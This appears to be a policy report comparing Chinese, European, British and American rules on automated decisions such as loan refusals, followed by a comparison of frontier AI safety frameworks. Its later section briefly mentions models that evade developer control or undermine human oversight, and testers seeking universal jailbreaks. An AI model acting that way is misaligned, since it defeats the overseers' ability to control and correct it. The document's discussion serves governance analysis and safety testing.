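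A provider may be liable for a user's violation even before it receives a notice. According to *技术不是“免责牌”* (*People's Court Daily*, 2026), members of the court's adjudication committee wanted companies to bear responsibility if they ignore obvious infringements. The committee did not write a separate article on this, but it left judges free to apply the existing Civil Code rule that a provider is liable with the user if it knew or should have known of the violation.

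The opinion also confirms that a company must pay compensation if it uses algorithms to set unreasonably different terms for the same product and causes harm. Cover News' *依法规制大数据杀熟等行为 保护消费者权益* (2026) lists what judges should weigh:

- whether the difference seriously harms customers' rights to know, choose and trade fairly;
- whether the company built individual terms from people's preferences, browsing records, or willingness or ability to pay;
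- whether it acted against good faith and business ethics.

A discount open to every student would probably pass this test, but charging a woman a higher fare because her searches suggest she must reach a funeral the next day would probably fail. Ordinary compensation might still be too small to justify a lawsuit, since a woman who overpaid by 60 yuan could recover only that amount. If she also proved fraud, consumer law would raise the extra damages to at least 500 yuan, but an unfair price need not involve a false statement.

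### When a company cannot or will not explain

The opinion contains a general principle that courts should protect people's right to know and to choose in automated decisions. A company that fails to explain an algorithm does not necessarily lose, because transparency is one factor in judging fault and a judge can weigh it against the others.

The rule on evidence is stricter in copyright cases. According to *China Youth Daily*'s *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), a writer who sues an AI developer must first show that the system produced the text and that it closely resembles her own. If the developer denies infringement, it must present evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model runs, supported where necessary by scientific theory. Li Jian, who heads the intellectual property division of the Supreme People's Court, said this is because the technology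 is complex and opaque, and outsiders can't obtain the evidence.

That reason also applies to a refused loan, but the court set this rule for copyright. A loan applicant has to rely on PIPL's presumption of fault and the ordinary rules of evidence. Under one of those rules, if a party, such as the lender, controls evidence and refuses to produce it without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim about what it would show.

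In China National Radio's *智能汽车事故理赔举证责任如何分配* (2026), judges from the Beijing Financial Court applied the rule to a hypothetical car accident. The driver's insurance policy covers up to 2 million yuan, or 4 million if driver assistance was on. The driver claims the higher limit, but the insurer can't tell from its data whether driver assistance was on. The driver must prove the accident, the loss and the contract, and offer some initial evidence that driver assistance was on. He can then ask the court to order the carmaker to hand over its data.

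If the carmaker refuses without good reason, or its records have unexplained gaps, the judges would draw a conclusion against it. They would reject the claim for the higher limit if the main obstacle is that the driver or policyholder won't produce dashcam video they control. These are the judges' views on a hypothetical case, not a ruling. The dispute is also about whether a function was on, not why an algorithm made a choice.

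If a lender deletes the record of an application or refuses to produce it, the court may assume that the record would hurt the lender's case. This rule on withheld evidence shouldn't apply to a lender that produces every record but can't trace a neural network's reasoning, because that lender has hidden nothing. It could still lose under PIPL if it can't show that it tested the network and checked doubtful refusals. If the records contain trade secrets, the court can examine them in private.

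Judges will often need help to understand the evidence they receive. An expert could, for example, rerun a stored application with one fact changed. Article 17 of the opinion tells courts to guide the parties in producing evidence and to use specialists such as technical investigators and expert assistants. *People's Court Daily* reports that the committee strengthened this article during drafting by adding that courts "should" do so.

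### Voluntary guidance as a yardstick

Recommended standards and the Framework are not law, but they can help a judge decide whether a company was at fault by giving some idea of what careful companies do. The opinion directs judges to consider the measures a company took and those that were technically possible. A loan applicant could point out that, under the recommended standard GB/T 45392-2025, companies should arrange for humans to intervene in automated decisions, and ask why the lender had not done so.

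This use of the standard is likely but not an established rule, because Article 3 names no standard and doesn't mention the Framework. Zhao, a practising lawyer, expects a company's safeguards, technical records and complaint handling to affect its liability. Wen Yuheng, a scholar, also expects that regulators may use the Framework as a benchmark, according to China Daily. No court is known to have found a company at fault for ignoring the Framework.

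If judges treated every departure from voluntary guidance as fault, companies could rightly object that this made the guidance compulsory without a decision by the legislature. A small lender with a simple scorecard may have good reasons to skip a measure designed for neural networks, and should be able to give them. Following a standard should not excuse everything either. A lender that meets every recommendation but ignores 50 complaints about the same wrong data is still careless.

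Some guidance will also be much more useful to judges than the rest. TC260's advice on explainability sets no threshold that a court could apply, but its advice that government users record when staff reject an AI's decision is specific enough to check. If a lender kept such a record, and it showed that officers had overruled the program only twice in 10,000 refusals, a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask why.

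## How European, British and American law treats automated decisions

The European Union (EU), Britain and the United States address the same problems as PIPL, but in different ways. The EU restricts important decisions that a program makes alone. Britain now allows most of them if the company offers safeguards. The United States has no general rule, but lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used a program. All the rules compared here are binding law except an American memo on federal agencies, which is government policy.

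### The European ban and its exceptions

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects, whereas the Chinese right to refuse helps only people who use it.

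The ban has three exceptions, none of which is in PIPL. A company may let a program decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person contest the decision, put their own case and get a human to intervene. An online lender can therefore usually automate its refusals, but it must provide a human reviewer for applicants who want one.

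In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. A company would be able to rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision. This bill was separate from the one that amended the EU's AI law in 2026.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. The company normally has one month to reply. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its non-binding preamble. Two cases about credit scores largely settled the question.

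### Two credit scores in court

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox. Otherwise, applicants could not have found out how their score was calculated, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell them.

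This makes it harder for a company to escape the rule by calling its program's output a recommendation. A Chinese lender could still try that argument under PIPL.

The second case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which did little to explain the refusal.

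An Austrian court ordered the company to explain itself, and another appointed an expert to work out what that required. The expert wanted CK to receive:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she was given for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

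The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The national court could instead accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain a decision.

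The word "actually" means that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, and can't substitute a simpler calculation that gives a different answer. TC260 included the same condition of faithfulness in its voluntary guidance in 2024, but European companies are legally required to meet it.

The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. PIPL doesn't set out a comparable procedure.

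### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. It classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, including assessing whether someone is creditworthy, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that develops a system is normally the "provider" under the Act, and a bank that uses it is the "deployer".

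| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider supplies instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and how to interpret its output | The deployer |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it | The deployer's staff |
| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, keeps logs for at least six months and tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them | Staff and the people affected |
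| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | People significantly and adversely affected |

A bank's customer can't use Article 13 to demand the instructions, but the bank would struggle to explain a refusal without them. Article 14 requires that staff be able to stay aware of automation bias, which can lead a clerk to confirm everything the system produces. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

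The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a human takes part. This fills a gap in the GDPR, under which a lender can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having an officer make a real decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

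Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind a lender or its supplier. They may also take longer to apply to older systems, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline instead.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement concerns the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, so a customer could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. The lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. The lender's reading fits the purpose of the delay better, so for now a customer is safer relying on the GDPR where possible.

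### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, including the near-ban in Article 22. Parliament relaxed that near-ban in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026.

Companies no longer need to fit an important automated decision into one of the three exceptions. They can rely on almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests if these outweigh the effect on the person. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

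For example, an employer that lets a program reject 9,900 of 10,000 job applicants would previously have had to show that this was necessary for a contract, or get explicit consent that applicants were free to withhold. It can now rely on its interest in handling so many applications, provided it treats applicants fairly, gives them information about the decision, and lets them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

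The safeguards apply only to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". An employee clicking "confirm" 9,900 times shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what does count, which could make the law clearer but also lets a government weaken the safeguards without a new Act.

Applicants can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision. British courts may consider the two European judgments on credit scores but don't have to follow them, because both came after Britain left the EU. The rules also cover government departments. Britain has a public register of algorithms, but it gives individuals no right to challenge a decision. Police forces have separate rules, with similar safeguards and wider exemptions.

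Britain's new law is closer to China's approach than the old one was. Both countries generally let companies automate decisions and give people rights afterwards. Britain's law is clearer about the right to human intervention, while China's right to an explanation can apply even if a human made the final decision.

### American rules on loans, jobs and benefits

No US federal law gives people a general right to refuse an automated decision or to have one explained. Congress has instead regulated particular fields. For loans, the most important law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

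Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

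California has the most detailed state rules. Its privacy regulator's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Those parts cover significant decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

California's rules cover a system only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human review takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. PIPL contains no comparable test. The drawback of the Californian test is that a business whose human review meets these conditions no longer has to provide notice, access or an opt-out. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in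 *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* (2025), suggests adding human review to avoid these obligations.

Businesses still covered must tell people about the system before using it. If a person asks, they must explain how the system processed that person's data, what output it produced and how they used that output. They must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions. Government bodies and small businesses below the privacy law's thresholds don't have to comply.

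Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that omits the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first version was "pretty aggressive".

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, so a company doesn't automatically avoid the law by adding a human reviewer. The company has to tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a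 human reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. This definition is useful, but a lender could still refuse a review by arguing that it would cost too much for a small loan. Companies must keep records for at least three years after each decision, whereas PIPL's three years may run from the impact assessment.

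Some details were still unsettled this autumn. The state attorney general issued revised draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The draft kept the January date, but the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

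The main AI-specific rules for federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that decides who gets a disability benefit would normally qualify.

Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and keep suitable human oversight. They must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the systems, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver. The memo replaced one from 2024 that had also told agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, let them opt out.

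Agencies must follow the memo because it is a White House instruction. A person who is refused a benefit can't sue merely because an agency ignored the memo, but they can rely on older law. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution entitles people on welfare to notice and a hearing before the government stops their payments. That duty still applies when an agency uses software to make the decision.

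### One loan refusal in three places

In the earlier example, an online lender refused a man because he had scored 580 points, 70 short of the pass mark, with two late payments on his record.

If a program alone rejects someone's loan application in Germany, the GDPR entitles the applicant to learn which of their personal data the lender used and how. The lender could explain, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had no late payments. The applicant can also correct false records, present their case and ask for a human to intervene. If the lender relied heavily on a credit agency's score, the applicant can demand an explanation from the agency too.

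He may also benefit from a newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision. The lender must promptly tell him about the refusal and, where relevant, mention the automated processing and his right to a human assessment. For loans, this largely makes up for the delay to the AI Act.

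A loan applicant in California would probably have no right under the state's new rules to opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human. The rules count lending as a significant decision, but Wyrick Robbins notes that the underlying privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That normally includes what the applicant told the lender in the application.

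Federal law still requires the lender to give him specific reasons, such as his two late payments. The lender doesn't have to tell him how many points he lost, what score he needed or how to reverse the result. If a large Californian landlord's program rejected his rental application using only data he supplied, he could have an opt-out or a human appeal from January 2027.

Colorado would treat the loan differently. Its law covers some data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and the right to correct data applies despite the usual exception for financial information. From January, a lender there can combine the federal letter with the state notice if the letter satisfies both laws. The applicant can also ask for human review.

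In China, a person can ask which factors counted against them and refuse a solely automated decision, but the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) sets no deadline and doesn't expressly guarantee human review.

Which system helps the applicant most depends on what went wrong. If one of the late payments was recorded by mistake, the American letter has a big practical advantage, because the lender must give him reasons even if he doesn't know his rights. If he did pay late because he was in hospital, reasons alone won't get him the loan. He needs a person who can take his circumstances into account, and European law gives him the clearest route to one.

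### Similar words and different institutions

These comparisons concern what the rules require on paper. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) describes the EU's approach as rights-based, the American one as market-driven and the Chinese one as state-centred. These labels fit some of the rules, but no one would expect Article 24 of PIPL from them, since it gives individuals a right that most Americans don't have.

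A more serious objection is that the same right protects people less when weaker institutions enforce it. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, and people can challenge their decisions in court. The CAC is both a government regulator and a Communist Party office, and Chinese courts work under Party leadership and can't strike down a national law for violating the constitution.

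The difference matters most when the state makes the decision. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible welfare fraud. The judges found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. A Chinese court can overturn an individual fine or refusal but would be very unlikely to stop a national system.

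State access to data also affects the comparison. In Europe, when a company gives a regulator a trade secret so that the regulator can settle a customer's complaint, the regulator's officials are bound by professional secrecy. Chinese officials also owe companies confidentiality, but China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A lender may accurately explain how it uses someone's data without explaining what the state does with it.

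Western governments also obtain private data, sometimes secretly. In 2020 the EU's highest court found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Western systems differ from China's in how far people can challenge such access.

Defenders of the Chinese system can also point out that Western rights are often delayed or go unused. The EU postponed most of its high-risk AI duties by 16 months, Colorado abandoned its first law before anyone had to follow it, and California's automated decision rules still don't bind businesses. CK had a final court order in October 2019, but the Austrian authorities refused to enforce it, and the Court of Justice didn't rule until February 2025. Few people would pursue a case for those 64 months over a phone contract that would have cost her 640 euros in that time.

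Enforcement can also be limited. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first financial year, on the assumption that the new law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days' work a week. People can't bring their own lawsuits under the law.

Independent institutions can also fail for years. The Dutch tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring program, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the country's highest administrative court long upheld the authority's harsh repayment demands. The data protection authority eventually fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021 for how it had used people's nationality.

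As the defenders say, a legal right is poor evidence of what happens to most applicants. For an ordinary loan refusal, the differences between China and the West may be smaller than their political systems suggest, and the CAC can force companies to change much faster than CK's judges did. But slow courts can produce rules that help people who never sue. SCHUFA now owes explanations to others because one applicant challenged it, and in 2025 it announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that consumers can check. The Dutch cases also show a court and a regulator acting against their own government. China has no comparable public record, which is the strongest reason not to assume that similarly worded laws protect people equally.

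### The individual rights compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Explanation owed | Right to refuse or to human review | Covers government? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** PIPL, Article 24; in force | Major effect on the person; the right to refuse also requires a solely automated decision | An explanation on request, with no set content or deadline | Right to refuse; no express right to human review | Yes | CAC, other authorities and courts; mainly superiors for state bodies |
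| **EU:** GDPR, Articles 15 and 22; in force | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied, normally within a month of a request | Ban with three exceptions; human review under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes; separate rules for criminal justice | Independent authorities and courts |
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 86; start date open to dispute | Significant, adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system, even with human involvement | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Neither | Yes, with exceptions | National authorities |
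| **Britain:** UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D; in force | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; its logic on request | Human intervention and a right to contest | Yes; separate rules for police | Data protection regulator and courts |
| **US:** federal credit law; in force | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Specific main reasons, given in the notice or on request | Neither | Yes, when it lends | Federal regulators and courts |
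| **California:** privacy regulations; these duties start on 1 January 2027 | Significant decision without real human involvement; much lending data exempt | How the system used the person's data, and its output, on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | No | State privacy regulator and attorney general |
| **Colorado:** SB 26-189; starts on 1 January 2027 | Technology materially influences an important decision with a bad result | The decision and the technology's role, within 30 days | Human review if commercially reasonable | Covers public benefits, but applies to those "doing business" in the state, so an agency's own duties are unclear | Attorney general only |

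## How Western safety frameworks for AI developers compare

The closest Western counterparts to TC260's Framework are an American risk framework, an EU code of practice, laws in California and New York, and AI companies' own safety policies. Unlike the GDPR and Colorado's new law, which can help someone whose loan application a program has refused, these documents tell AI developers how to test a model before releasing it. They differ from the Framework, and from each other, in what developers must disclose, how developers must show that a model behaves predictably, and who can stop the model.

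### The American risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST wants AI systems to be "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable", among other things.

NIST separates three ideas that TC260 treats as one. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why, in terms that mean something to the user. For the woman whose bank scored her at 54 points when she needed 60, transparency is a record that the program refused her the loan, explainability is the rule for adding up her points, and interpretability is telling her that the program refused her because of her debts. NIST also treats transparency as a condition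 of accountability, since people can't hold a developer responsible for something they can't see.

NIST advises organisations to make systems predictable by testing them before and during use and documenting the results. It also advises assigning people to override or switch off any system that stops working as intended. NIST's framework, like TC260's, lacks a pass mark.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the two documents and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. American states have used NIST's work in their own laws. In Texas, for example, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI.

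### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Those duties, which are separate from the high-risk duties the EU postponed, have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to comply with the Act.

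Under the code's transparency chapter, a developer records a model's design, size, training data, computing power and energy use on a standard form. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can ask for the rest. The code encourages developers to publish the information but doesn't require them to.

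The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American organisation that tests AI models, shows what following this chapter involves. The developer always analyses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and estimates when they will. It then tests each model with the best available methods for drawing out its full abilities, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

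The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but under the AI Act the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

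### California and New York

California's SB 53, binding law since 1 January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

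Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, even to weaken its promises, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the state can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

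Congress could still replace both state laws. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and two members of the House of Representatives circulated a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act.

Neither state requires official approval before a release. The American government has, however, used export controls to stop a leading model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after its public release in June.

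| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | What the developer discloses | How it shows that a model is safe | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Whatever the organisation judges suitable | Tests and records, with no pass mark | The organisation |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Full reports to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Tests against its own risk tiers, often with outside evaluators | The developer or the Commission |
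| California, SB 53 | Binding law | Its framework and a summary of its risk assessments, to the public | Assessments against its own thresholds | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding law from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The developer |
| China, Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | General facts, with no fixed audience | Tests and risk grades, with no pass mark for explainability | The company; the CAC under separate binding rules |

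SB 53 doesn't require a developer to explain how its model reasons, and the EU code treats readable reasoning only as one possible safeguard. Both rely on testing what a model can do, whereas TC260 also asks for explanations.

### How a company framework works

The laws let developers set the thresholds, so a lot depends on the companies' own policies. METR proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The list includes companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none in China.

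Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It is built around "critical capability levels", abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm without further safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes one such level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

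Suppose the company suspects that a new model could help a small group make a chemical weapon. Under version 3.1, it would go through five steps:

1. It identifies the risk and the people who might misuse the model.
2. It assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.
3. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and protects the model from theft.
4. It assesses the risk that remains.
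5. It decides whether that risk is acceptable.

If a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a "safety case", a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also prepares one before its own staff use them on a large scale, because a model could cause harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

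Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for models that might have enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, welcomes this earlier warning but finds the new levels vague. The framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so an outsider can't tell which level covers an attack that might kill 20 people.

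A safety case is also limited by the testing behind it. Under METR's template, testers spend thousands of hours trying to find a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. If they find none in 3,000 hours, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of finding one is below about one per 1,000 hours. Outsiders need to find only one, and they may spend far longer looking.

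Google DeepMind's framework is weakest on who can stop a model. The GovAI review criticizes it for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts may take part "as needed", with no rule about when. Other companies have similar problems. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override the internal safety advisory group.

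The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. The companies have an argument, since a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge that depends on rivals may never take effect, and customers and regulators can't rely on it.

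### The Chinese industry's commitments

Chinese developers made their main collective promise in December 2024, when 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on advanced risks. The commitments are voluntary, and they are much less specific than Google DeepMind's framework because they contain no capability thresholds.

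Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), originally signed the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments went further in one important respect, as signatories promised to publish a safety framework and define the risks they would consider intolerable.

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western company framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark unacceptable danger. Developers may release a model below the yellow line with routine precautions. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control, and developers should suspend development or release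 of a model beyond the red line.

When the laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models that summer, none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are out of date. In August 2026 Concordia AI, which runs a separate monitoring platform, announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

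The framework is a proposal that no company has to follow. It may matter more in future, because Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, also chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting on 31 March 2026.

### How much developers publish

The most recent broad comparison of Chinese and Western developers is the AI Safety Index, published by an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The non-profit's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five replied, including Z.ai but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the non-profit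 averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | B- | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | D | F | D- | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D | F | D- | C- | 0.87 |
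| xAI | D | D- | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | D- | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | D- | F | F | F | 0.33 |

The "Risk assessment" column is the most relevant to safety testing. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, and checks by outsiders. All three Chinese companies failed in this column, and none has published a full safety framework.

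The main gap in the index is between three leading developers and everyone else, rather than simply between China and the West. The Chinese companies average 0.74 overall, close to the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral. On current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta, xAI and Mistral.

The index also favours Western practices. Its ten information-sharing indicators include whether a company reported to a G7 scheme, signed the EU code and joined the Seoul commitments. A Chinese company that files its test results with the CAC gets little credit, because the reviewers can't see them. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but it can't supply evidence that companies and officials keep secret. A company that gets an F for risk assessment published little about its tests, but may have done more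 testing than it disclosed. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks without publishing the results.

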